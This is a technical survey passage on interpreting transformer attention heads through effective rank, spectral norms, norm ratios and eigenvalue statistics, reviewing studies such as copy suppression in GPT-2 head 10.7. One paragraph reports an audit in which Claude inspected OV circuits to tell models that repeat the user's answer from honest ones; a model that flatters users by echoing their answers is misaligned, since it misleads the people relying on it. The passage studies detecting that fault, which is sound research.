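Given these results, if W_QK has a lower effective rank than W_OV, this may be because weight decay acts on them differently, rather than because heads attend in simpler ways than they copy. Similarly, if one model's heads have lower effective ranks than another's, this may only be because the developers used different training settings.

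Comparing heads within one model is safer because they normally all get the same weight decay. But a singular value persists only if it improves the model's predictions enough to offset that decay. A head that the model hardly uses should therefore lose directions too, and its low rank would look the same as that of a head with a narrow but important job, though ablation can distinguish them.

### Rank during training

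Effective rank can fall as a network learns to generalize, as in grokking, where a small network fits its training examples early, does badly on new examples for a long time, and then suddenly succeeds. Yunis reproduced grokking with a one-layer transformer that learned modular addition (as on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2) and with a 12-layer network without attention that classified handwritten digits. In both cases, the effective rank of the weight matrices dropped at the same time as the error on new examples.

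Weight decay accounts for part of this. Without it, no low-rank solution developed in the standard set-up. However, when Yunis trained on 90% of the data without weight decay, success on new examples still coincided with a drop in rank. For modular addition, a drop in rank is also expected when the network finds the solution, because earlier work had shown that it solves the task with a low-rank Fourier decomposition.

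In a second experiment, Yunis trained two networks with the same architecture on the same images, one with true labels and the other with random labels, which it could only memorise. Both reached zero training error, but the middle layers had a clearly lower effective rank with true labels. This is better evidence that rank reflects structure in what a network has learned. But the experiment measured whole layers in a network without attention heads, so we can't infer from it what a low rank means for one head in a language model.

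A healthy-looking spectrum can also accompany serious errors. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained a 12-layer model with Meta's OPT architecture on 100 million words. They tested it on pairs of one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence from 67 grammatical categories. At the last five checkpoints, the model still preferred the ungrammatical sentences on average in 23 categories. For example, it tended to prefer sentences like "Patrick is about to talk to" over ones like "Patrick is irritating to talk to". They suggest that common word pairs such as "is about" caused this error early in training and that further training didn't correct it. They considered some categories poorly designed, but not this one.

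Meanwhile, the attention weights showed no sign of trouble in any of the 12 layers:

- The 99% count for W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O started at about 590 and fell gradually to between 550 and 575.
- The smallest singular values did not collapse to zero.
- The ratio of the Frobenius norms of W_Q and W_K stayed within 5% of one at every checkpoint.

Manna and colleagues concluded that all the layers were working and that training was "proceeding healthily". Their checks, which were designed to detect collapsed layers, rule out collapse but do not measure whether a layer has learned the right thing.

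These numbers are also limited as evidence about individual heads because they were computed from the full 768-by-768 matrices, which stack the weights of all 12 heads in a layer. If one head shrank from 64 directions to one, the exact rank of the stacked matrix would fall only from 768 to 705. An untrained matrix scored about 590 out of 768 because random singular values are unequal, so a score well below the maximum is not by itself a sign of learning.

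The norm ratio is even less informative. W_Q and W_K start with similar norms, and for a given product of the two matrices, the weight decay penalty is smallest when their norms are equal. The model was trained with weight decay of 0.1, so the optimiser would tend to produce a ratio close to one whether or not the model learned any grammar.

### The rank of attention patterns and outputs

Some papers report the effective rank of a head's attention pattern or outputs instead of its weights. These ranks depend on the text as well as the weights, and they can differ greatly from those of W_QK or W_OV.

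The rank of an attention pattern can differ greatly from the rank of W_QK. If W_QK is zero, its rank is zero and all scores are equal, so each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. For three tokens, the pattern has rows (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and its rank is 3. For 512 tokens, its rank is 512. The pattern has full rank because of the causal mask, which prevents tokens from attending to later ones. Without the mask, all the rows would be identical and the rank would be one. Conversely, if a head always attends to the first token, its pattern has rank one whatever the rank of W_QK.

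*Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry* (Li and Yao, 2026) studies how the effective rank of an attention pattern grows with text length. In their idealised model, a fixed number of scores are very large and the rest stay small. With a causal mask, the stable rank and the entropy rank computed from squared singular values both grow like the logarithm of the length. The entropy rank computed from unsquared singular values grows at least as fast as the cube of that logarithm. A rank reported for an attention pattern should therefore be accompanied by both the formula and the text length.

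A head's outputs depend on which stream vectors occur as well as on its weights. If W_OV has singular values of 3 and 1, but the vectors it reads typically have a component of 1 along the first input direction and 30 along the second, the head writes 3 along the first output direction and 30 along the second. The direction with the smaller singular value then contributes more to the output. If the head always attends to the same token in the same context, its output never varies, whatever the rank of W_OV.

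*Spectral Probe-Circuits* computes its participation ratio from a head's outputs. It takes the output at one chosen position in each of 2,000 examples, stacks these vectors into a matrix, and computes the entropy rank from the matrix's squared singular values. It uses the outputs before W_O, so the ratio's exact value also depends on the head's arbitrary internal coordinates.

The main test used a 51-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, some of which contained a secret code that the model later had to repeat. In one training run, four of the 16 first-layer heads, each of dimension 32, specialised in this task, and they were distinguished by high rank rather than low. Early in training their participation ratios were around 2, because they attended to much the same default position in every example. The ratios rose to between 22 and 25 as the model learned the task and the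 heads began to attend to the code, which differed from one example to the next.

Ablation confirmed that these four heads mattered:

| Heads removed (first layer) | Accuracy on the code | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| none | 84.3% | 1.71 |
| the four heads with rising ratios | 15.1% | 1.82 |
| four matched control heads | 84.7% | 1.80 |
| all 16 heads | 12.9% | 3.96 |

Removing the four heads damaged ordinary text prediction about as much as removing the controls did, but only the four heads' removal affected the code. Removing them one at a time had much less effect, with accuracy between 59.6% and 83.1%.

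Heads with a high participation ratio mattered in both training runs of the model, but in the second run the measure missed others that mattered just as much. It identified four heads in the last two layers, and removing them cut accuracy from 52.6% to 27.3%. Removing the four first-layer heads it had identified only in the earlier run cut accuracy slightly further, to 25.1%.

In larger models, the measure generally indicates activity that varies with the input, not a particular function. Among the 30 highest-ranked heads of a 124-million-parameter model, 14 attended mainly to their own position, nine attended mainly to the previous token, and five were induction heads. In Pythia 410M, only three of the 11 heads with strong induction behaviour were among the top 30. Removing the six highest-ranked heads lowered accuracy on repeated sequences from 3.7% to 2.1%, while removing all 11 induction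 heads lowered it to zero. Values can also be high before any learning has occurred. First-layer heads in the Pythia models start training with participation ratios of about 60 because their random attention mixes many tokens, and these ratios then fall to between 2 and 30. For this reason, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* sums the ratio over all of training and uses attention patterns to sort the heads by function.

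In Pythia 1B, removing one random set of control heads, matched by layer to 11 candidate induction heads, raised accuracy from 4.05% to 36.05%. Removing eight other random sets, one at a time, gave accuracies from 0.65% to 28.30%. With that much variation, a single random set cannot show whether the effect of removing the candidates is unusual.

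## Norms and spectral norm ratios

Effective rank does not depend on scale. Doubling every entry of W_QK doubles the head's scores and may make its attention much sharper, but it leaves the effective rank unchanged. Researchers use norms, which do measure scale, to estimate how sharply a head could attend and how much it could write. They often divide one norm by another to get a ratio they can compare across heads.

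### Several ratios with one name

"Spectral norm ratio" has more than one meaning. For example, a head's W_QK might have singular values 3 and 1 and its W_OV singular values 4 and 3, in a layer where the other heads' OV matrices have an average spectral norm of 2.

| Ratio | Value for this head |
|---|---|
| Largest to second singular value of W_QK | 3/1 = 3 |
| Spectral to Frobenius norm of W_QK | 3/√10 = 0.95 |
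| Spectral norm of W_QK to that of W_OV | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Spectral norm of W_OV to the average of the other heads in the layer | 4/2 = 2 |
| Spectral norm of W_Q to that of W_K | any positive number |

The last row has no fixed value because multiplying W_Q by 10 and dividing W_K by 10 raises the ratio a hundredfold while W_QK stays the same. In grouped-query models, the norm can also depend on how the weights are stored, because some software keeps a copy of the shared key matrix for each query head. *GQA-μP* (2026) proves that placing r copies of a matrix side by side multiplies its spectral norm by √r, so four copies double the norm of the stacked key matrix without changing any head.

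Mechanistic Validity's *B05 — Norm Trajectory* defines the "Spectral Norm Ratio" as the average spectral norm of W_OV over the heads in a proposed circuit, divided by the average over all other heads. Mechanistic Validity's page on singular values also uses the ratio of the largest singular value to the second largest, which is a poor test for copying heads because they need many directions.

The ratio of spectral to Frobenius norm usually appears as stable rank, which is one divided by the square of that ratio. *Mind the Gap* (2024) describes a "spectral gap" between the largest and second singular values of the attention pattern, not the weights. Li and Yao also use attention patterns, comparing heads within a layer by the stable rank of their patterns. In GPT-2, the highest stable rank in a layer was typically about four times the lowest.

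### What the norms limit

The spectral norm limits both the scores and the output of a head. A dot product is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths, and W_QK x_j is at most ‖W_QK‖₂ times as long as x_j, where ‖·‖₂ is the spectral norm. With d_h for the head dimension, this gives

|score(i, j)| ≤ ‖W_QK‖₂ ‖x_i‖ ‖x_j‖ / √d_h

When the head attends to position j, it writes the vector W_OV x_j, whose length is at most ‖W_OV‖₂ ‖x_j‖. The attention weights are positive and sum to one, so an average over several positions can't be longer than the longest of these vectors.

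In GPT-2 small, once the layer normalisation parameters are folded into the weights, every vector a head reads has length √768, or about 27.7. Ignoring biases, an attention score is therefore at most 768/8 = 96 times the spectral norm of W_QK, and the length of the head's output is at most 27.7 times the spectral norm of W_OV.

*AUBER* (2020), a method for removing heads from the language model BERT, bounds a head's output by a constant times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of W_V. The bound is valid, but it leaves out W_O, so a change of coordinates inside the head can change the bound without changing what the head adds to the residual stream.

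Scores can be far below the limit, because a score reaches it only if the query vector lies along the top query direction and the key vector along the matching key direction. For vectors in random directions, the root-mean-square score is about the Frobenius norm of W_QK divided by 8. This is 1 if all 64 singular values equal 1, and 0.125 if one equals 1 and the rest are zero, although the limit is 96 in both cases. Real stream vectors are not random, so a head's actual scores depend on how those vectors line up with the head's singular directions.

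The scale matters because the softmax exponentiates the scores. Scores of 1 and 0 give attention weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Multiplying the scores by five changes the weights to 0.993 and 0.007. Only differences between scores count, so scores of 101 and 100 also give 0.73 and 0.27. A large W_QK may therefore add much the same amount to every score and barely change the attention weights.

A very small norm is more informative. *Learning Less Is More* (2026) proves that for one of N keys to receive a share of at least 1 − ε of the attention, the highest and lowest scores must differ by at least

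ln((N − 1)(1 − ε)/ε)

For a 99% share, the required score gap is 4.6 with two keys and 11.5 with 1,024, GPT-2's maximum text length. Scores between −96‖W_QK‖₂ and 96‖W_QK‖₂ can differ by 11.5 only if the spectral norm is at least 0.06. Without biases, a head with a smaller norm can't give 99% of its attention to one of 1,024 tokens on any text. If the norm is larger, we can't tell from it whether the head ever does.

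A single norm for W_QK also doesn't distinguish long queries from long keys, either of which could make it large. *QUEST* (2026) points out that a longer query scales up all of a position's scores, which sharpens its attention, whereas a longer key raises one token's score for every query that points in a similar direction.

### Comparing norms between matrices and layers

W_QK converts two vectors into a score, while W_OV converts one vector into another, so their norms have no common unit. Suppose we double the embeddings, every W_O and every MLP output, including biases, in a GPT-2-style model. This doubles everything that enters the residual stream, but layer normalisation cancels the doubling, so every head reads the same vectors as before and the predictions don't change. W_QK is also unchanged, but every W_OV has doubled, so the ratio of W_QK's norm to W_OV's has halved. A ratio above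 1 therefore doesn't show that a head is better at choosing where to attend than at moving information.

Layer normalisation also makes OV norms hard to compare between layers. The residual stream usually grows with depth as more components add to it. If its length is 50 in an early layer and 500 in a late one, a write of length 5 is a tenth of the stream's length in the early layer but a hundredth in the late one, and the next normalisation shrinks it accordingly. A late head therefore needs a larger W_OV to have the same influence on later layers' inputs.

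Mechanistic Validity treats a spectral norm ratio above 1.5 as a sign that circuit heads can amplify signals substantially more than other heads. But most heads in the indirect-object circuit are in the second half of GPT-2 small, and Yamagiwa and colleagues found that norms in that model vary by layer. A high ratio might therefore only reflect where the circuit lies. Dividing each head's norm by the average for its layer would avoid this problem.

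Mechanistic Validity also describes a high spectral norm as necessary, though not sufficient, for a large causal effect. This is true only of some minimum norm, since a head with W_OV close to zero can't do much. A head with a below-average norm can still have a large effect if it writes along a direction to which later heads respond strongly.

Yang and colleagues tested whether norms can identify the heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that look up information far back in a text, comparing heads only within the same layer. In each layer, they used a measure to choose half the heads, let those attend to everything, and restricted the rest to the first 128 tokens and the latest 256. If they chose the right heads, the model should still do well on LongBench, a set of 21 long-text tasks.

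| How they chose the unrestricted heads | Average LongBench score |
|---|---|
| No restriction on any head | 48.65 |
| Effective rank of W_QK | 47.55 |
| Frobenius norm of W_QK | 40.05 |
| Spectral norm of W_QK | 39.59 |
| Stable rank of W_QK | 32.46 |
| At random | 30.89 |

Selecting by either norm recovered about half of what random selection lost, so the scale of W_QK carries information about long-range attention. This may be because picking one token out of thousands requires a wide range of attention scores. Effective rank recovered nearly all of the loss, while stable rank, which combines the two norms into a ratio, was barely better than chance. The choice of norm mattered on some tasks. On LongBench's synthetic tasks, the Frobenius norm scored 64.20, almost the same as effective rank, while the spectral norm scored 42.99.

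### Idle heads can have large norms

Many heads in trained models give most of their attention to the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. That token's value vector is often close to zero, so the head writes almost nothing. In the less common diagonal pattern, each token attends to itself. Neither pattern moves information between tokens. Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026), in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, worked out how large the weights must be to produce each pattern.

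Their simplest case has n tokens with perpendicular vectors of length one. For a sink, W_QK must give a score of κ to the first token from every query and zero to all others. A rank-one matrix does this, with a single singular value of κ√n. For the diagonal pattern, each token must score κ with itself and zero with the rest, which takes κ times the identity matrix, with n singular values of κ. With 64 tokens:

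| Norm of W_QK | Sink | Diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm | 8κ | κ |
| Frobenius norm | 8κ | 8κ |
| Nuclear norm (sum of singular values) | 8κ | 64κ |

Both heads score their top token above the others by the same margin. But the sink has eight times the spectral norm, so ranking by spectral norm would put the sink, which does nothing, above a head that attends just as sharply. Ranking by nuclear norm reverses the order. Weight decay on W_Q and W_K in effect penalises the nuclear norm, so it favours sinks.

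The attention weights are only part of the cost. A diagonal head can write a useful update to each token, whereas a model with a sink has to produce that update in its MLP layer. Súkeník and colleagues therefore compared the sum of squared weights in a whole block, consisting of one head and an MLP layer. In their task, some types of token must copy the token before them, and the other "dormant" types only need an update to themselves. For texts of T tokens, they prove that any block using the diagonal pattern costs at least

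2√(2/3) κ √(m r (T − 1)(T − 2) / (dB))

where m is the number of copying or dormant types, whichever is smaller, r is the number of dimensions that the position vectors span, d is the dimension of the stream, and B is a constant that is larger when the position vectors are less evenly spread. With the rest fixed, doubling the length of the text roughly doubles this minimum. The cost of a sink depends on length only through the position vectors, and with a suitable choice of them it grows no faster than the logarithm of T. When they trained such blocks with r fixed, the cost grew in proportion to about T^0.94 for the diagonal pattern and T^0.09 for the sink.

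A second theorem covers tokens that fall into groups with similar vectors. To make each token attend to itself and not to a near-duplicate, W_QK has to magnify small differences, so the diagonal pattern requires a larger norm as the tokens in a group become more alike. For a sink, W_QK only has to distinguish the first token from the others.

The theory fits how common the two patterns are. Heads with at least 40% of their attention on the diagonal made up 6% of heads in GPT-2 medium, 9.5% in Gemma 7B and 0.6% in Llama 3.1-8B. Over 90% of Llama's heads must have been sinks, because that 0.6% was more than a tenth of the heads that were not. However, the theorems cover only a single-head block with absolute positions, and Súkeník and colleagues leave a rigorous version for rotary embeddings to future work. The theorems explain why training might favor sinks, but they don't give a norm above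 which a trained head must be a sink.

### Norms and failures in training

The best evidence that the scale of W_QK affects behaviour comes from failed training runs. In *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) tracked the entropy of attention, which is high when a token spreads its attention evenly and zero when it attends to a single token. In several kinds of model, training became unstable at the same time as entropy fell close to zero.

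They also proved a lower limit on entropy. Let s be the spectral norm of W_QK times that of XXᵀ, where the rows of X are the token vectors. For T tokens, with no causal mask, the entropy is at least

ln(1 + (T − 1)β) + s√(T(T − 1)) β / (1 + (T − 1)β), with β = exp(−s√(T/(T − 1)))

For 1,024 tokens, uniform attention has an entropy of 6.93. The lower limit on entropy is 6.43 when s is 5, 0.49 when s is 10, and 0.00004 when s is 20, so a modest increase in the norm can remove the guarantee against collapse. But s is usually much larger than these values. For 1,024 of GPT-2's normalised vectors, the spectral norm of XXᵀ is at least 1,024, so a W_QK with a spectral norm of 1 gives an s of at least 128, even after the division by 8. The limit is then practically zero and gives no information about how the head attends.

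Zhai and colleagues found firmer evidence by multiplying all attention scores in an image model by ten partway through training. When they did this at epoch 10, while the learning rate was still rising, entropy dropped to almost zero and training became unstable. When they did it at epoch 50, the model recovered, though with lower accuracy than an undisturbed run. Larger scores can therefore cause instability, but the effect depends on when they appear.

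The proposed remedy, σReparam, divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm and multiplies it by a learned scalar. All eight training configurations converged with it, including seven that had diverged without it. But σReparam applies to every linear layer, and layer normalisation was also removed from its usual place before each block, so the result can't show that controlling W_QK alone would have been enough.

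Later work found that the norm of W_QK doesn't by itself determine whether attention concentrates on a few tokens. Bao, Hataya and Karakida (2024), in *Self-attention Networks Localize When QK-eigenspectrum Concentrates*, analysed a simplified model with a symmetric W_QK and a linear approximation to the softmax. In this model, attention concentrated when the eigenvalues of W_QK had a non-zero average and little spread. Symmetric matrices with eigenvalues (2, 2) and (2, −2) have identical norms, but only the first meets this condition.

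*Taming Transformer Without Using Learning Rate Warmup* (Qi, He and colleagues, 2025) tracks the spectral norm of W_QK through successful and failed training runs. In an image model whose training failed, the norm rose slowly, then jumped to around 200,000 as the loss diverged. In one that trained successfully, it levelled off at a moderate value. The paper also reports two kinds of attention entropy collapse. In the harmless kind, each token attended to itself and W_QK had many singular values of similar size. In the kind that accompanied crashes, fewer than ten directions accounted for nearly all of the sum of squared singular values.

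The diagonal pattern is the harmless kind. A sink has the concentrated spectrum that Qi and colleagues associate with crashes, yet sinks are common in models that trained successfully. A concentrated W_QK in one head is therefore not a sign of failure unless its scale has also grown extremely large.

Their remedy uses another spectral norm ratio, the spectral norm of an update to a weight matrix divided by that of the matrix itself. Whenever the ratio exceeds about 0.005, the optimiser lowers the learning rate. An image model trained this way without warm-up reached 80.58% accuracy, against 80.22% for the standard method with warm-up. The standard method without warm-up crashed. Like σReparam, the rule is not specific to W_QK.

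Engineers also track W_Q and W_K separately. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) reports that in a run without QK-norm, the product of their largest singular values grew before the gradients and loss spiked. This product is an upper bound on the spectral norm of W_QK and can far exceed it. In the earlier example with diag(10, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 10), the product is 100, although W_QK has a norm of 1. In *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that monitoring should track changes in W_QK itself, because changes in the two factors can cancel or reinforce each other. They look at recent updates because the random initial values obscure small changes in the full weights. When they deliberately introduced rounding errors into the attention computation of an 8-billion-parameter model, the singular values of the updates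 looked abnormal about 4,000 steps before the loss began to rise.

*Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) lists QK-norm, QK-Clip, σReparam and soft-capping as ways to keep attention scores small. Soft-capping compresses the scores themselves, so it limits them however large W_QK becomes. Norms of W_QK are therefore not comparable between models that use different methods.

### A ratio for sensitivity to position

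A norm ratio can also compare two parts of the same computation. Bento uses one to measure how strongly a head with rotary position embeddings can respond to position. Subtracting W_QK from the head's query-key matrix at distance Δ leaves the part that changes with position:

P(Δ) = W_Qᵀ (R(Δ) − I) W_K

The positional ratio ρ is the average of ‖P(Δ)‖_F² / ‖W_QK‖_F² over the distances Δ = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the model's context length. It doesn't change when W_Q or W_K is rescaled, or under any change of coordinates that preserves the head's behaviour at all distances.

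For a head with one rotary pair and W_Q = W_K = I, the ratio at a distance where the pair has turned by an angle θ is 2(1 − cos θ). If the pair turns by 60 degrees per token, the ratio is 1 at distance 1 and 3 at distance 2, for an average of 2. If it turns by one degree per token, the average over the same two distances is 0.0008. Heads that rely on slowly turning pairs therefore have a low ρ. ρ can exceed 1, as in the first case, so it is not a percentage.

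Bento proves that, if W_QK is not zero, ρ is zero exactly when P(Δ) is zero at every sampled distance, because an average of squares is zero only if every square is zero. When ρ is zero, the scores between any two stream vectors are the same at all those distances. A high ρ guarantees only that some vectors would get different scores at different distances, and those vectors may never occur in real text.

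Induction heads match tokens by content wherever they occur, so Bento expected them to have a low ρ. He compared ρ with induction scores on repeated random sequences in four models:

| Model | Rank correlation of ρ with induction score | Where the ten strongest induction heads lie |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | lowest 14% of ρ |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | lowest 17% |
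| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | lowest 30% |

He concludes that a low ρ is necessary but not sufficient for induction. The evidence clearly supports the claim that it is not sufficient, because the lowest 30% of Mistral-7B's 1,024 heads contains about 300 heads, far more than the ten strongest induction heads.

The data can't establish that a low ρ is "necessary" for induction. All 40 strong induction heads have a fairly low ρ, but a single strong induction head with a high ρ would refute the claim, and the cut-off for "low" ranges from 7% to 30% depending on the model. The proposition doesn't establish necessity either, because it only covers what a head with ρ = 0 can't do. Bento acknowledges that a head with a high ρ may ignore position on a given input, in which case it could still perform induction on the text that the model processes in practice.

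The correlations could also have other causes. Most heads in a model are not induction heads, so a rank correlation over all heads depends largely on how the other heads rank. Previous-token heads, for example, should combine a high ρ with a low induction score. Depth may also contribute if both quantities vary by layer. Bento doesn't compare heads within layers, and the reported p-values, all below 10⁻⁴⁰, don't rule this out. Heads in Mistral-7B also share key matrices in groups of four, so they are not independent observations. A direct test would change how strongly an induction head responds to position, leave its content matching intact, and measure whether induction gets worse.

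Bento tested a practical application with YaRN, which changes the rotary frequencies so that a model can handle longer texts. He used it to extend Mistral-7B's context length fourfold, applying it either to all heads or only to the half with the highest ρ, and measured perplexity, where lower is better.

| Version of Mistral-7B | Perplexity at 512 tokens | Perplexity at 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
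| Original | 7.63 | 5.44 |
| YaRN on all heads | 19.37 | 162.96 |
| YaRN on the half with the highest ρ | 12.92 | 130.34 |

Changing only the selected half of the heads did less damage, but changing fewer heads might do less damage regardless of which ones are changed. We would need a run that applies YaRN to a random half, or to the half with the lowest ρ, to credit the improvement to the ratio. Both text lengths were also within the range the original model handles, so the experiment didn't test whether the selected heads help with longer texts.

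## Eigenvalue signs: does a head copy or match?

Norms and effective rank can't distinguish a head that copies tokens from one that suppresses them, because both measures depend only on singular values. Replacing W_OV with −W_OV turns one head into the other without changing any singular value. It does flip the signs of the eigenvalues, so Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to look for heads that copy tokens and heads that match a token with an earlier copy of itself.

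### The positivity statistic

To see the effect of W_OV on tokens, we multiply it by two more matrices. The embedding W_E turns a token into a stream vector, and the unembedding W_U turns a stream vector into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. The product W_U W_OV W_E, called the full OV circuit, has one row and one column for each of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2 small's vocabulary. The column for "Mary" lists what the head adds to every token's logit when it attends only to "Mary", and the diagonal entry in that column is the effect on "Mary" itself.

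The full QK circuit, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, contains the attention score for every pair of tokens. Its diagonal entries show how strongly each token attends to another copy of itself.

Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, gives the positivity statistic for either circuit as

Σ λ_i / Σ |λ_i|

where the λ_i are the eigenvalues. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs whose imaginary parts cancel, so the result is a real number between −1 and 1. The diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1 scores 1, while a matrix with eigenvalues √3 and −√3 scores 0. Random matrices score close to 0, because they have about as many positive as negative eigenvalues.

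Adhikari calls the statistic the fraction of positive eigenvalues, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes it as the number of positive eigenvalues, but counting them can give a different answer. If the eigenvalues are 1, 1, 1 and −10, three quarters are positive, but the statistic is −7/13, or about −0.54.

The statistic takes little computation because the full OV circuit has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the 64-by-64 matrix W_V W_E W_U W_O. It is the same for W_QK and its transpose, so it doesn't depend on which convention a paper uses.

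An eigenvector of the full OV circuit is a weighted mixture of tokens. If its eigenvalue is positive, attending to that mixture raises the logits of the same tokens in the same proportions. For example, the weights might be positive for singular words and negative for plural ones, so that singular words promote other singular words, and likewise for plurals. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, so a positive statistic means that tokens raise their own logits on average.

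In a one-layer attention-only model, Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads were copying heads by this measure, which agreed with their own inspection of the matrices.

### The first test on induction heads

Induction heads copy the token they attend to, so their OV circuits should have positive eigenvalues. They match tokens by K-composition with a previous-token head, and the product that describes this matching, W_Eᵀ W_QK^ind W_OV^prev W_E, should also have positive eigenvalues.

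Elhage and colleagues computed both statistics for the heads of a two-layer attention-only model and plotted them against each other. All the induction heads lay in the extreme corner where both were high.

They considered whether this was circular, because they had first noticed these heads for their strong K-composition, and the QK statistic partly measures the same product of matrices. They answered that strong K-composition gives no reason to expect either positive eigenvalues or positive OV circuits. This is right, because reversing the sign of W_OV^prev would reverse the signs of that product's eigenvalues but leave the composition score unchanged.

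The result supports their account of how induction heads work in this model. Using the statistics to find induction heads in a new model would also require that few other heads fall in the same corner.

Elhage and colleagues were not confident that this was the best statistic, partly because copying is hard to define. In somewhat larger models, they saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words instead of the words themselves. Matching can also be inexact. A 2026 article on the Transformer Circuits Thread describes a head that matches line endings by their "ee" sound and then copies exactly as an ordinary induction head does. A matching statistic based on token identity could miss such a head.

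### Positive eigenvalues without copying

Elhage and colleagues also warned that a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still make some tokens less likely to be repeated. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, A and B, and the full OV circuit is the matrix with rows (1, 10) and (0, 1). Both eigenvalues are 1, so the statistic has its maximum value, 1. But the column for B is (10, 1), so attending to B adds 10 to A's logit and only 1 to B's, and the head mostly predicts A instead of copying B.

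M also sends the vector (1, −1) to (−9, −1). The cosine between them is −0.62, so the output points largely the opposite way.

This can happen because M is non-normal. A normal matrix commutes with its transpose, and its eigenvectors can be chosen perpendicular to one another. If all its eigenvalues are positive, it only stretches or shrinks a vector along those perpendicular directions, so the output can never point away from the input. M has only one eigenvector direction, (1, 0), and its eigenvalues don't describe what happens to vectors in other directions. M can also stretch a vector by a factor of 10.1, although both eigenvalues are 1.

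One check is to divide the sum of the squared absolute values of the eigenvalues by the squared Frobenius norm. This ratio is 1 for a normal matrix and 2/102, or about 0.02, for M. Another is to compute the statistic for the average of M and its transpose, which has rows (1, 5) and (5, 1) and eigenvalues 6 and −4. The statistic is 1 for M but 0.2 for this average.

The statistic can also be misleading for normal matrices, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax output. A 2×2 OV circuit in which every entry is 1 has eigenvalues 2 and 0 and a statistic of 1, but it raises both logits equally and so changes no probability.

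The same problem can reverse the statistic's sign for a QK circuit. If a head's QK circuit is the 2×2 identity matrix, the head scores each token's match with itself 1 point higher than its match with the other token, and the statistic is 1. Subtracting 5 from every entry leaves all attention weights unchanged, but the eigenvalues become 1 and −9 and the statistic drops to −0.8. Subtracting each row's average from a QK circuit, or each column's average from an OV circuit, removes such offsets without changing the attention weights or predictions.

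If W_OV has rank one, the full OV circuit has at most one non-zero eigenvalue. If there is one, the statistic is 1 or −1. A rank-one head can therefore get a perfect copying score, even though copying needs many directions.

Despite these cases, Elhage and colleagues considered positive eigenvalues strong evidence of copying, because such eigenvalues are unlikely to occur by chance and agreed with the other signs of copying the team checked. One of those signs, how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's, would have revealed the problem with M.

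### Testing what a head writes

Wang and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the name movers in GPT-2 small. They took the stream vector at a name after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by a head's OV matrix, and converted the result to logits. This simulates a head that attends only to that name. The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples in which the name's logit was among the five highest. All three name movers scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers scored 98% when the sign of the OV matrix was reversed first, compared with 12% for an average head.

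Path patching results were consistent with these signs. The name movers directly raised the model's margin for the correct name, while heads 10.7 and 11.10 lowered it.

Computing the copy score requires running only a small part of the model, and the score measures what happens to individual tokens instead of an average over the vocabulary. But it covers only names, and it assumes that the head attends to them. Wang and colleagues checked that assumption separately on the indirect-object task, where the name movers gave the correct name 59% of their attention on average. The more these heads attended to a name, the more they wrote in its direction.

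*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tests whether a head copies by changing the value vector at the position it reads from. The vector at the first mention of the repeated name is replaced with one for a different name, and the rest of the prompt is left unchanged. The head's output should follow the new name if it copies, but stay the same if it only detects that some name was repeated. The paper bases its causal claim on this test and on replacing the heads' outputs. It treats copy scores as supporting evidence, because a head's output can look like copying even if that part of the output does not cause the model's behaviour.

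A copying pattern can still be useful for finding a model's faults. In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), Claude looked for copying in OV circuits to distinguish models that repeat the user's answer from honest ones. It was right for all three pairs of models, but guessing would achieve that one time in eight. The task was also unusually favourable, because in half the data the faulty model only had to copy one of a few label tokens, which makes copying easy to see in the weights.

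### Head 10.7 and copy suppression

The most thorough check of this kind of weight evidence concerns head 10.7, one of the negative name movers. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) argue that this head has one main function on all kinds of text. When earlier layers predict a word that already appears in the context, the head attends to that word and lowers its logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again, and the head suppresses it, which makes "war" more likely.

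They examined the diagonals of both circuits instead of the eigenvalues. They also replaced W_E with the output of the first MLP layer for each token, because later layers of GPT-2 small hardly use the original embedding. Deleting that embedding from the residual stream after the first MLP layer slightly reduced the loss, from 3.047 to 3.044.

For 84.70% of tokens, the OV circuit put the token itself among the ten that the head suppressed most when attending to it. On real text, this held in 78.24% of cases where the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, so the weights predicted the head's output well. In many of the remaining cases, the head may have suppressed a close variant, such as "prison" after "prisons". The tokens it suppressed least were mostly function words such as "of" and "the".

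For the QK circuit, McDougall and colleagues used a token's unembedding vector as the query, to represent a position where the model is about to predict that token. For 95.72% of tokens, the highest-scoring key was the same token. The match was much weaker with ordinary token inputs on both sides, so the head attends to copies of the token that the model is predicting, not copies of the current token. The standard QK statistic uses W_E on both sides, so it doesn't represent this query.

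They then tested the explanation by removing everything else the head does. On the OV side, they kept only the part of each output that lowers the logit of the attended token. On the QK side, they kept only the outputs from the 5% of context tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the rest with averages. They measured the change in the model's predictions using KL divergence, which quantifies how much two probability distributions differ. To get the share explained, they divided this divergence by the divergence from replacing the head's whole direct effect with its average, then subtracted the result from one.

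| What they restricted | Share of the head's effect explained |
|---|---|
| Outputs (OV) | 81.1% |
| Attended tokens (QK) | 95.2% |
| Both | 76.9% |

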